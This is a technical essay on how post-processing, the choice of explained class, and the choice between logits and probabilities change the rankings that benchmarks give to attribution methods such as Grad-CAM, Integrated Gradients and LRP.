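# How post-processing and the choice of explained class affect comparisons of attribution methods

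## How attribution methods are compared, and where hidden choices enter

An attribution method scores each part of a trained model's input by how much it contributed to the model's output. The parts are pixels for an image classifier, words or pieces of words for text, and columns for a table of patient data. For images, the full set of scores, called the attribution map, is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers want these scores because a neural network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network produced a particular output.

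Attribution methods often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Benchmarks are meant to show which method to prefer, but before a map is scored, an evaluator has to choose a class to explain and an output number, and post-process the map in several ways. These choices can change which method scores higher, even though the methods themselves stay the same.

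### The map and the main methods

Write f for the model, reduced to a single output number, and x for an input with d features. An attribution map is then a list of d real numbers, one per feature:

φ(f, x) = (φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_d)

A classifier has one output per class, so the formula makes no sense until somebody says which number f stands for.

The plain gradient is the oldest of the methods that matter here. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of a class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the feature's own value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing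 there", such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property with the name completeness.

SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradient maps. Grad-CAM, in the version from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. It then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero (an operation known as ReLU). On the VGG network, this gives a grid of only 14 by 14 cells. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and redistributes it backward through the layers, using rules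 that keep the total constant.

Two other methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output drops. LIME hides many random subsets of the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores.

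Attribution methods can rank features differently even when each is computed correctly. For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3), the plain gradient is (2, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give (2, 3), which ranks the second feature higher. With a baseline of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2), and the first feature gets no attribution because its value equals its baseline. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that most disagreement between methods is of this kind, arising because the methods measure different effects against different, often implicit, baselines, and not mainly because some explanations are worse.

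One more piece of vocabulary concerns the output. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit z, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σₖ exp z(k)

Softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so the probability of "dog" can rise because the logit of "cat" fell. The inventors of attribution methods chose different numbers to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM on the score before softmax, while Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution problem for a function with values between 0 and 1.

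### Four kinds of test, none with the full answer

Deletion and insertion tests evaluate an attribution map by how the model's output changes. The deletion test removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and measures how fast the output falls. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores features in the same order. If the map is good, the output should rise quickly.

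Overlap tests compare the map with an object a person has marked in the image. The Pointing Game counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. Mass accuracy is the share of total attribution inside it. Rank accuracy counts how many of the K highest-scoring pixels fall inside the region, where K is the region's size. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap of two regions by their combined area. The Grid Pointing Game (GridPG) tiles images of different classes into a grid and measures the share of positive attribution that lands in the target class's cell, so it needs no hand-drawn boxes. A map that spread its attribution evenly over a two-by-two grid would score 0.25.

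Some tests are designed so that the evaluator knows beforehand what the model relies on. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses small hand-built models with known formulas. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) introduces DiFull, a test that cuts the connections between grid cells so that a cell's pixels cannot affect the output for any other cell. Other evaluators train the model to respond to a secret trigger, then check whether the attribution map highlights it.

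Randomisation tests replace the model's weights with random numbers. An attribution map that explains the model should change as a result. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, look much the same afterwards, which remains one of the strongest points against the method.

None of these tests has a full ground truth. As the toy model above suggests, this is because a pixel's contribution is undefined until one chooses what to compare it with. Each test also has its own weakness. Deleting pixels creates images unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the pixels mattered. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also reports that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to what replaces the missing pixels. Retraining the model on the altered images makes them familiar, but the evaluator is then testing explanations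 on a different model.

Overlap tests assume that the model relies on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. The leaf may well have helped the model classify the image, but an overlap test would count those pixels as errors. GridPG has a similar problem when two dog breeds share a grid, since features of one dog can raise the score for the other breed.

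Tests with planted answers come closest to checking whether an attribution is correct, but they still leave choices open. The known formulas in *XAI-Units* yield a correct attribution only relative to a chosen baseline, and DiFull rules out attribution in the wrong cells without fixing how to divide it among the pixels of the right one. Failing a randomisation test is strong evidence against a method, but a useless method can still pass. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests for a related reason, which was that every test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

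If a true map existed, an evaluator could try each setting and keep the one under which that map scored best. Without one, the evaluator has nothing outside the benchmark to show which setting is right.

### The pipeline, step by step

Between the trained model and a league table of methods lie nine steps. Papers seldom list them all, and some steps are optional.

1. **Choose the class.** Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, explain the class that the model predicted. The Pointing Game, as Selvaraju and colleagues describe it, uses the class of the annotated object. On a misclassified image these are different classes.
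2. **Choose the output value**: the logit, the probability, or a contrastive output, meaning the difference between one class's score and the scores of others.
3. **Compute the map.** The baseline, the amount of noise and the network layer enter here.
4. **Treat sign and colour channels.** A colour image yields three numbers per pixel, some of them negative, and most scoring rules want one. Reducing them to one is pooling.
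5. **Normalise.** Methods produce numbers on very different scales. Min-max normalisation shifts and stretches a map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1.
6. **Smooth or resize**, for example to enlarge Grad-CAM's coarse grid to the size of the image.
7. **Threshold.** For their localisation test Selvaraju and colleagues keep the pixels above 15% of the maximum and draw a box round the largest connected segment.
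8. **Score** the result with one of the tests.
9. **Rank** the methods, usually by their average score over many images.

Pipelines apply these steps in different orders. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) sets out one for brain scans: take absolute values, smooth over about 4 millimetres, scale to the 99th percentile, cut off at the 99th percentile, and then compute mass accuracy. The order is also a choice, and it can change the result. Suppose two neighbouring points have attributions of +1 and −1. Taking absolute values before smoothing leaves both at 1, while smoothing first cancels them to 0.

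The stated purpose of that brain-scan pipeline is a fair comparison across methods and subjects. Nishankar and colleagues give a similar reason for taking the absolute values of all their maps and min-max scaling them. Treating every method alike removes one problem but leaves another.

### What makes a choice a confound

A confound is a choice that differs between methods, or suits some better than others, so that its effect is mistaken for a difference in quality. A setting is one complete combination of the choices above. Write s(m, t) for the score of method m under setting t, and suppose first that the score is a simple sum:

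s(m, t) = q(m) + b(t)

Here q is the quality of the method, and b is a bonus or penalty that the setting t applies equally to every method. When methods A and B are compared under the same setting, b cancels, and the gap between their scores is q(A) − q(B) for any t. Such a setting can lower every score in the table by 0.2 without changing the ranking.

The cancellation fails if A and B use different settings, because b(t₁) − b(t₂) then stays in the gap. This happened in the original Grad-CAM paper, which reported a top-1 error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for the plain gradient on the ImageNet localisation task with VGG-16. The gradient's maps had gone through GrabCut, an algorithm that segments an image by colour, whereas Grad-CAM's had gone through the 15% threshold. Grad-CAM might have had the lower error anyway, but we can't tell from this comparison. Differences in network layer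 have caused the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last layer and gradient methods at the input, so the gradient methods have to explain a much bigger part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied all methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared.

The cancellation also fails when the setting suits one method better, and here equal treatment is no help. The sum needs a third term for the interaction between method and setting:

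s(m, t) = q(m) + b(t) + i(m, t)

The gap between A and B is now q(A) − q(B) + i(A, t) − i(B, t). If the interaction difference has the opposite sign to the quality difference and is larger in magnitude, the ranking of the two methods reverses. Methods close in quality are therefore the most vulnerable to rank reversal, and people tend to be interested in benchmarks when the methods are close.

Post-processing can change which method wins even when both methods are processed the same way. Suppose an object covers the first two of four pixels, method A gives (3, −3, 1, 1), and method B gives (2, 2, 1, 1). The score is mass accuracy, the share of total attribution that falls inside the object. With absolute values, A scores 6/8 = 0.75 and B scores 4/6 ≈ 0.67, so A wins. If the evaluator instead sets negative values to zero, A drops to 3/5 = 0.60 while B stays at 0.67, so B wins.

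The effect of taking absolute values can depend on the attribution method. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) found, on a planted-answer benchmark, that this step consistently helped gradient-based methods and made little difference to Grad-CAM. The effect can also depend on the source of the map. In the heart-signal experiments of *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), absolute values worked best for maps on the standard 12-lead recording, but lowered the rank correlation to −0.07 for maps carried over from that recording to a three-dimensional reconstruction. Rankings also vary with factors other than these settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports highly divergent rankings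 across models, datasets and test protocols.

### Where the method stops and post-processing starts

Post-processing is anything done to a map after the method has produced it and before it is scored, but it can be unclear where the method ends and post-processing begins.

The ReLU in Grad-CAM belongs to the method, since it is part of the published formula and Selvaraju and colleagues give a reason for it. They want only the features that support the class, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlight other objects and localise worse. Yang and colleagues removed it for their experiment on sign, because taking absolute values does nothing to a map with no negative values. Their finding that sign makes little difference to Grad-CAM therefore applies to an altered version of the method.

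The plain gradient is defined less consistently. Simonyan and colleagues defined the map as the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels, so their definition specified how to handle both sign and channels. Four years later, Smilkov and colleagues treated taking the absolute value as a visualisation choice that depends on the dataset. On handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive gradient carries meaning, while on ImageNet photographs the absolute value gave clearer pictures. Sarpong and Commey present both versions under the same name.

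SmoothGrad also has two versions, and the difference between them matters more. Smilkov and colleagues average the signed gradients, while Sarpong and Commey's formula takes absolute values before averaging. Sarpong and Commey themselves note that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whereas the absolute version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign under noise scores near zero in the signed version and high in the absolute version.

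*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, counts even SmoothGrad as post-processing, under the heading "Postprocessing for Denoising". That seems a stretch, because SmoothGrad has to run the model again on noisy images and can't be computed from a finished gradient map. Whether a step needs the model is a decent test, and by that test SmoothGrad counts as a method. The test does not settle how to classify the ReLU or the absolute value, which need only the map. Multiplying by the input is an intermediate case, since it needs the image but not the model. Smilkov and colleagues list it among visualisation techniques, others treat gradient times input as a method in its own right, and Integrated Gradients has a similar factor built in.

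Only convention can settle whether the remaining disputed steps belong to a method. The least arbitrary convention is to treat the method's first published formula as the method and anything added later as post-processing. By this convention, an evaluator who scores signed gradients is testing a variant of the plain gradient and should name it as one. Applying the same step to every method can also affect them differently. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values for all thirteen of their methods. This does not change the plain gradient, which they define with the absolute value included, or Grad-CAM, which has no negative values left. But it removes the signs from Integrated Gradients, so its scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in output.

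## Choosing which predictions and which class to explain

A classifier trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, computes a score for each class for every image, and most attribution methods can produce a separate map for each score. An evaluator has to choose which class to explain, usually the class the model predicted, the true label (the class the dataset gives for the image), or some other class, such as the runner-up.

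The predicted class and the true label differ only when the model is wrong, so the choice between them matters only for those images. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) compared Grad-CAM and related methods on twelve networks, whose accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images ranged from 69.8% for ResNet-18 to 85.8% for the much larger Swin-L. The two choices therefore produce different maps for about 15,000 images with ResNet-18 and about 7,000 with Swin-L.

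It isn't always clear which class a published score refers to. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes the Pointing Game as checking the object of the predicted class, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as using the class of the annotated object. Two papers could therefore report Pointing Game scores for the same network but have explained different classes on every image it misclassified.

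### Predicted class or true label

Earlier comparisons of Grad-CAM variants often explained the true label. Cai considers this reasonable for a consistently accurate network, but argues that otherwise the network's accuracy becomes a confound. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 misclassified a photo of a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The Grad-CAM map for "hammerhead" highlights the shark's tail, while maps for correctly classified sharks cover the whole body. Cai suggests that a user could infer that the tail's resemblance to a hammerhead caused the mistake. One picture is weak evidence for that, and hiding the tail to see whether the prediction changed would have been a better test. Still, a map for "tiger shark" could not have raised the suspicion, because it explains a class the network did not predict.

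A little algebra shows how accuracy gets into the score. Let a be the network's accuracy, C(m) the average score of method m on the images the network classified correctly, and W(m) its average score on the rest. The benchmark reports

S(m) = a·C(m) + (1 − a)·W(m)

Suppose method A beats method B by 0.04 on correctly classified images and loses to it by 0.12 on misclassified ones. At ResNet-18's accuracy of about 0.70, the overall gap is 0.70 × 0.04 − 0.30 × 0.12 = −0.008, so B wins. At Swin-L's accuracy of 0.86, the same calculation gives +0.018, and the ranking reverses only because a smaller share of the images is misclassified.

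The formula also holds for the predicted class, so the average still depends on accuracy after the switch, and Cai's argument is weaker than it sounds in this respect. The switch does make W(m) more meaningful, because it then measures how well a method explains the network's wrong predictions. With the true label, W(m) measures how well the method explains classes that the network rejected.

Some scores also give odd results when the explained class has a low probability. Average Drop, one of the measures in Cai's comparison, is the percentage by which the class's probability falls when the network is given only the highlighted part of the image. A fall of 0.01 is less than 2% of a probability of 0.60, but 50% of a probability of 0.02, which the true label of a misclassified image might have. A companion measure counts the images on which the probability rises, and a class that starts at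 0.02 has plenty of room to rise. Explaining the predicted class largely avoids these extremes because it has the highest probability.

Explaining the true label is easier to justify in overlap tests, because the map and the outline then at least refer to the same thing. For example, a photo may show a cat and a dog, with the label and the outline for the cat, while the model predicts "dog". An accurate map for "dog" highlights the dog and scores zero.

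Explaining the labelled class can still penalize a method for the model's mistake. If the model overlooked the cat, an accurate map for "cat" may highlight little inside the cat's outline, and the method gets a low score. Explaining the predicted class can also make the score too high. If the model calls a tiger shark a hammerhead because of its tail, the "hammerhead" map would score well against the tiger shark's outline, since the tail lies inside it.

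A single test can mix the labelled class and the predicted class. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and explains the labelled class. One of its tests removes every part except those the map marks as important, then checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. When the model misclassifies a bird, the map explains the labelled class but the test checks the predicted class, so a good map could fail. This mismatch matters little if the model is nearly always right.

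### What a filter throws away

Keeping only correctly classified images removes the need to choose between the predicted class and the true label, because the two are the same. Arras and colleagues do this in CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" They explain the predicted answer and compare the attribution map with the outline of the object the question is about. Their model answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, so the filter removed less than 2% of them.

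On ImageNet the same filter would discard 30% of the images for ResNet-18. These are the images that someone debugging the model most needs explained. The filter also gives each network a different set of images, which makes comparisons across networks unfair. An evaluator can fix this by keeping only the images that every network classified correctly, but those tend to be the easiest ones.

A filter is easier to defend when a test's assumptions require it. Hesse and colleagues drop misclassified birds from only one of their tests. That test assumes that the model relies on some set of parts sufficient to identify the species, and a wrong prediction suggests that the assumption fails for that bird.

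Filters can also change how the methods rank. Arras and colleagues report scores for all correct answers, for answers the model gave with a probability above 0.99999, and for questions about objects larger than 1,000 pixels. The table shows a selection, using the best-scoring version of each method. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the map from guided backpropagation.

| Method | Mass accuracy, all correct | Mass accuracy, high confidence | Mass accuracy, large objects | Rank accuracy, all correct | Rank accuracy, large objects |
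|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The confidence filter has a fairly small effect. Most scores rise by a few hundredths, although SmoothGrad goes from 0.02 ahead of guided backpropagation to 0.02 behind it.

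The size filter has a much larger effect. It raises the plain gradient's mass accuracy from 0.49 to 0.82 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.80, which puts the plain gradient ahead. The lead is only 0.02, but the plain gradient's median is also higher (0.93 against 0.90). Under rank accuracy, Integrated Gradients stays ahead of the plain gradient. Guided Grad-CAM overtakes Integrated Gradients under both measures, and Grad-CAM rises from last place to level with the plain gradient.

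A larger object also raises the score that a map can get by chance. Suppose a share s of the attribution lands on the object because the method put it there, and the rest lands at random. The expected mass accuracy is then

s + (1 − s)·p

where p is the object's share of the image. The cut-off of 1,000 pixels is about 6% of the 128-by-128 image that the model takes in, and less than 1% of the original render, so chance probably explains only a small part of a rise of 0.33. Nor can it explain the swap. For any p below 1, the method with the higher s gets the higher score, so a larger p narrows the gap between two methods without ever reversing it.

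Where the misplaced attribution goes may matter more. Arras and colleagues also measured the share of attribution that fell within the outline of any object in the scene, which was 0.97 for Integrated Gradients and 0.66 for the plain gradient. Subtracting the share on the target object shows that Integrated Gradients put 0.26 of its attribution on the wrong objects, and the plain gradient put 0.17 there. The share on the background was 0.03 for Integrated Gradients and 0.34 for the plain gradient.

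These two kinds of error could respond differently to size. For example, one method might give every target pixel one unit of attribution and scatter 300 units over the background, whatever the target's size. It would score 0.50 on a 300-pixel object and 0.80 on a 1,200-pixel one. A second method that always puts a quarter of its attribution on neighbouring objects would score 0.75 on both, so it would rank higher on the small object and lower on the large one. This may have happened in CLEVR-XAI, but that is a guess. The size filter was also meant to remove partly hidden objects, so the remaining questions were easier as well as about larger objects.

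Another kind of filter depends on the method instead of the model. Arras and colleagues discard data points on which Grad-CAM's map is zero everywhere, and those on which the numerical approximation for Integrated Gradients is off by 1% or more. The rule for Integrated Gradients checks numerical accuracy. But an empty Grad-CAM map explains nothing, so discarding it biases the comparison in favor of Grad-CAM, which still ranked last.

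### When each image holds one object

Some methods produce the same map for every class. A clear case is attention rollout, a method for transformers, which are networks that split an image into patches and let each patch draw on the others with weights known as attention. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write it as a product over the network's B blocks:

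rollout = (I + Ā₁)(I + Ā₂) ⋯ (I + Ā_B)

Here Ā is a block's average attention matrix, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the connection that carries each patch forward unchanged. No class appears in the formula. Chefer and colleagues add that several gradient methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, also give similar maps for different classes in practice.

A benchmark with one object and one explained class per image cannot distinguish a method that highlights any prominent object from one that finds the evidence for a particular class, because it only evaluates the map for the class of the object that is there. Arras and colleagues point out that even a rule that always picks the centre of the image does well in the Pointing Game. In their own results, Integrated Gradients and LRP score 0.97 and 0.96 against the outline of all objects, but 0.71 and 0.85 against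 only the object that the question is about.

In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18's least likely class for a photo of a cat and a dog was "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. A good map for the orchid should not concentrate on either animal. Cai faults GradCAM++ and LayerCAM, two Grad-CAM variants, for tending to highlight the foreground whichever class is explained, and calls them good localisers but not reliable explainers. Yet when Cai explained only the predicted class, LayerCAM and GradCAM++ were the top two methods on the main combined score for two of the four Swin networks.

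Repeating a benchmark with a different class is not enough to detect a method that gives the same attribution for every class. Chefer and colleagues ran deletion-style tests on ImageNet for both the predicted class and the true label. Rollout gives the same order of pixel removal in both cases, and the tests do not penalise this.

Even when an image contains two objects, the order in which pixels are removed affects the comparison. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares a new method with an existing one, GAE, on several images, including one where a zebra is the competing class. GAE gives the zebra some positive attribution, whereas the new method gives it negative attribution. When the test removes the pixels with the highest attribution first, the two methods perform very similarly, because the target object is removed before the zebra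 in both cases. When it removes the pixels with the lowest attribution first, the zebra disappears at the start under the new method, and the recognition rate for the target class rises. A standard deletion test can therefore miss attribution on the wrong class if it is smaller than the attribution on the target class.

### Explaining two classes on the same input

A more direct approach is to compute maps for two classes on one image and check that the maps differ in the right way. GridPG's image grids make this possible, but Hesse and colleagues note that the grids can be unlike any of the model's training images. The target sensitivity test in their FunnyBirds dataset avoids this problem by using ordinary images of single birds.

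For each bird, the test picks two other species, c₁ and c₂. Each shares exactly two parts with the bird, and the two pairs do not overlap. For example, the bird might have the beak and wings of c₁ and the feet and tail of c₂. The map for c₁ should then give more attribution to the beak and wings than the map for c₂ does, and the map for c₂ should give more to the feet and tail. Write P₁ for the total attribution on the pair shared with c₁, and P₂ for the total on the pair shared with c₂. Over N images the score is

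TS = (1/2N) Σ ( [P₁(map for c₁) > P₁(map for c₂)] + [P₂(map for c₂) > P₂(map for c₁)] )

where each square bracket counts 1 if the inequality is true and 0 if it is false.

A method that returns an identical map for both species scores 0, since neither inequality can hold. But two maps that differ only by random noise score about 0.5 on average. Two positive maps with the same pattern but different strengths also score about 0.5, because the stronger map has the higher value in both comparisons and only one of those counts as correct. The realistic floor is therefore 0.5, not 0, so middling scores are worse than they look.

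In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used the test to compare their new method of the same name with five others on a ResNet-50. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, scored 0.63 and Grad-CAM scored 0.68. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that does not use gradients, scored 0.85, and ConEx scored highest at 0.92. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM were much closer on the other FunnyBirds scores, with 0.70 against 0.72 for completeness and 0.56 against 0.57 for correctness. An evaluator who explained one class per image would have called them about equal. ConEx's lead deserves more caution, because the method was given the five bird parts as its concepts and the test scores those same parts.

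*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) pairs the top predicted class with a similar one, the highest-scoring other class from the same family, such as two kinds of car. It then removes the pixels that a map marks as favouring one class over the other and tracks the gap between the two probabilities. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Score-CAM narrowly beats Grad-CAM on the ordinary deletion test (14.59 against 14.73, where lower is better), but Grad-CAM does better on the two-class score (22.64 against 22.10, where higher is better). Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory, also swap order between the two tests. Both swaps also occur with a second network and on a second dataset.

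These swaps do not show the effect of the choice of class alone, because Elisha, Cohen and colleagues also adapted some of the methods to produce contrastive maps and changed the score. To isolate that effect, an evaluator would have to change only the class.

Arras and colleagues question such tests more fundamentally, arguing that an ordinary image classifier detects all the features in a picture whatever the class, and assigns them to classes only in its last layer. Similar maps for two classes may then describe the model accurately. They suggest that the demand for class-specific maps is slightly overstated for classifiers trained on single objects. FunnyBirds partly answers this doubt, since the two species share different parts with the bird. Even there, the maps should differ only if the model has learned to use those parts.

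### What speaks for each choice

The predicted class is the best default for deletion, insertion and other tests that track the model's output. It is the decision people want explained, and it is available without a label, which is usually missing in practice.

For overlap tests, it is better to explain the true label, because the outline marks the object that label names. The evaluator should report C(m) and W(m) separately, along with the number of images in each group. Readers can then see whether a method's lead comes from the model's mistakes, and recompute the average for a network with a different accuracy. An evaluator who filters by confidence or object size should likewise report the unfiltered scores next to the filtered ones.

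Either kind of benchmark is more useful if it also explains another chosen class, since this can expose a method whose maps do not depend on the class. That class works poorly as the only target, because the model may have little evidence for it in the image. The rule for choosing it should also be reported, because the choice affects what is tested. Explaining "orchid" for a photo of a cat and a dog is an easy test of whether a method responds to the class at all, while explaining a second kind of car for a photo of a car is a much harder test of whether it finds the right details.

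## Choosing the output value: logit, probability or difference between classes

After choosing a class, an evaluator must choose whether to explain its logit, its probability, or the difference between its logit and another class's. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, found that researchers and software often mix these up. Most methods that hide parts of the input explain probabilities, while most gradient methods explain logits. Integrated Gradients was meant for probabilities, but PyTorch classifiers usually output logits, so toolkits such as Captum often apply it to those. A benchmark that runs every method with its default settings may therefore give different methods different outputs to explain, which may account for part of the gap between their scores.

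### The gradient of a probability

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(c) = z(c) − log Σₖ exp z(k)

Now differentiate with respect to a pixel x. The left side becomes ∂p(c)/∂x divided by p(c). On the right, the derivative of the log-sum is Σₖ p(k) · ∂z(k)/∂x, because each logit's gradient gets the weight exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j), which is p(k). Multiplying through by p(c) gives the formula that Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive by a slightly longer route:

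∂p(c)/∂x = p(c) × [∂z(c)/∂x − Σₖ p(k) · ∂z(k)/∂x]

The sum is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by probability. A pixel scores high only if it raises the logit of class c by more than this average, so explaining a probability already contrasts the class with the others.

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the evaluator explains the first. Pixel A has a gradient of 2 on every logit. Pixel B has a gradient of 1 on the first logit and 0 on the others. The logit map gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. In the probability map, A scores 0.7 × (2 − 2) = 0 and B scores 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21, so the order reverses. A scores 0 because brightening it raises all three logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a photo of a husky, A might be fur, which many breeds share, and B might be the blue eyes.

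Moving the class's own term out of the average gives a second form of the same formula:

∂p(c)/∂x = p(c)(1 − p(c)) × [∂z(c)/∂x − Σ α(s) · ∂z(s)/∂x]

The sum runs over every class s other than c, and the weight α(s) = p(s)/(1 − p(c)) is the probability of s, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. In the example, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

With only two classes, one weight is left and it equals 1:

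∂p(1)/∂x = p(1)p(2) × [∂z(1)/∂x − ∂z(2)/∂x] = −∂p(2)/∂x

The two maps are exact opposites because the probabilities add up to 1. If the evaluator then takes absolute values, the maps for "tumour" and "no tumour" are identical, so a test that checks whether the maps for the two classes differ would fail even a perfect method. Some two-class models instead have a single output, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Wang and Wang prove that the weights of this single output correspond to the difference between the two sets of weights in the softmax version. Explaining one of the two softmax logits therefore isn't the same as explaining the single output, even when the models make the same predictions.

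### Very confident predictions

The factor p(c)(1 − p(c)) is 0.21 at a probability of 0.7 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. This drop does not change the order of the pixels in a plain gradient map, because every pixel gets the same factor, but it does make the map fragile. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that gradients of the loss are close to zero for very confident predictions, so noise can easily dominate them.

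The factor affects Integrated Gradients differently because it changes from step to step along the path. Steps where the probability is changing quickly contribute much more than steps where it is near 0 or 1. The logit version has no such weighting, so the two versions can rank pixels differently even when no shared gradient cancels out.

Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for path methods, such as Integrated Gradients. Yang and colleagues found roughly the opposite on their backdoor benchmark, where Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities and path methods did better with logits. This disagreement makes it hard to defend choosing the output value by type of method.

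Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw hardly any difference from the plain probability with Grad-CAM. This is expected, because the gradient of log p(c) is the gradient of p(c) divided by p(c), which is constant across the image. They did see a difference with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that gathers gradients along a path on which p(c) varies.

The gradient of the log-probability still shrinks for confident predictions, because it keeps a factor of 1 − p(c). The log-odds, log[p(c)/(1 − p(c))], remove this factor, so their gradient is exactly the square bracket in the second form of the formula. An evaluator can therefore explain the log-odds to get the same contrast as the probability without the shrinking gradient.

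### Identical predictions with different logit maps

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because softmax divides it out again. This property is known as shift invariance. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the amount can be any function g of the input:

z′(k) = z(k) + g(x), so ∂z′(c)/∂x = ∂z(c)/∂x + ∂g/∂x

The new model gives the same probabilities and has the same training loss, but its logit map also contains ∂g/∂x, whatever its pattern. The probability map stays the same because ∂g/∂x is also in the average that gets subtracted, so it cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. A weighted sum of logits is unaffected by such shifts exactly when its weights add up to zero, as they do for a difference between two logits.

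In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM on logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Grad-CAM on probabilities gave the same maps as before the change.

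Nobody would alter a network this way by accident, so it matters how large the shared part is in ordinary networks, and there is some reason to expect it to be small. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, with respect to logit k is p(k) − t(k), where t(k) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Both p and t sum to 1 over the classes, so these gradients sum to 0. Each step of ordinary gradient descent therefore does not change the average of the final layer's class weights, and weight decay only shrinks it. The starting weights are random, so with 1,000 classes their average is close to zero. This argument fails for optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately.

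Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients in ordinary networks look sensible because they reflect what images of a class typically look like, which isn't the same as how the classifier tells classes apart. To test this, they trained several versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, strengthening the link between the logits and the distribution of images in one version and weakening it in another. They used each version's gradient maps to pick the least relevant pixels, replaced these pixels in the images, and measured the accuracy of the unmodified network. Maps from the strengthened version preserved the unmodified network's accuracy better than that network's own maps did.

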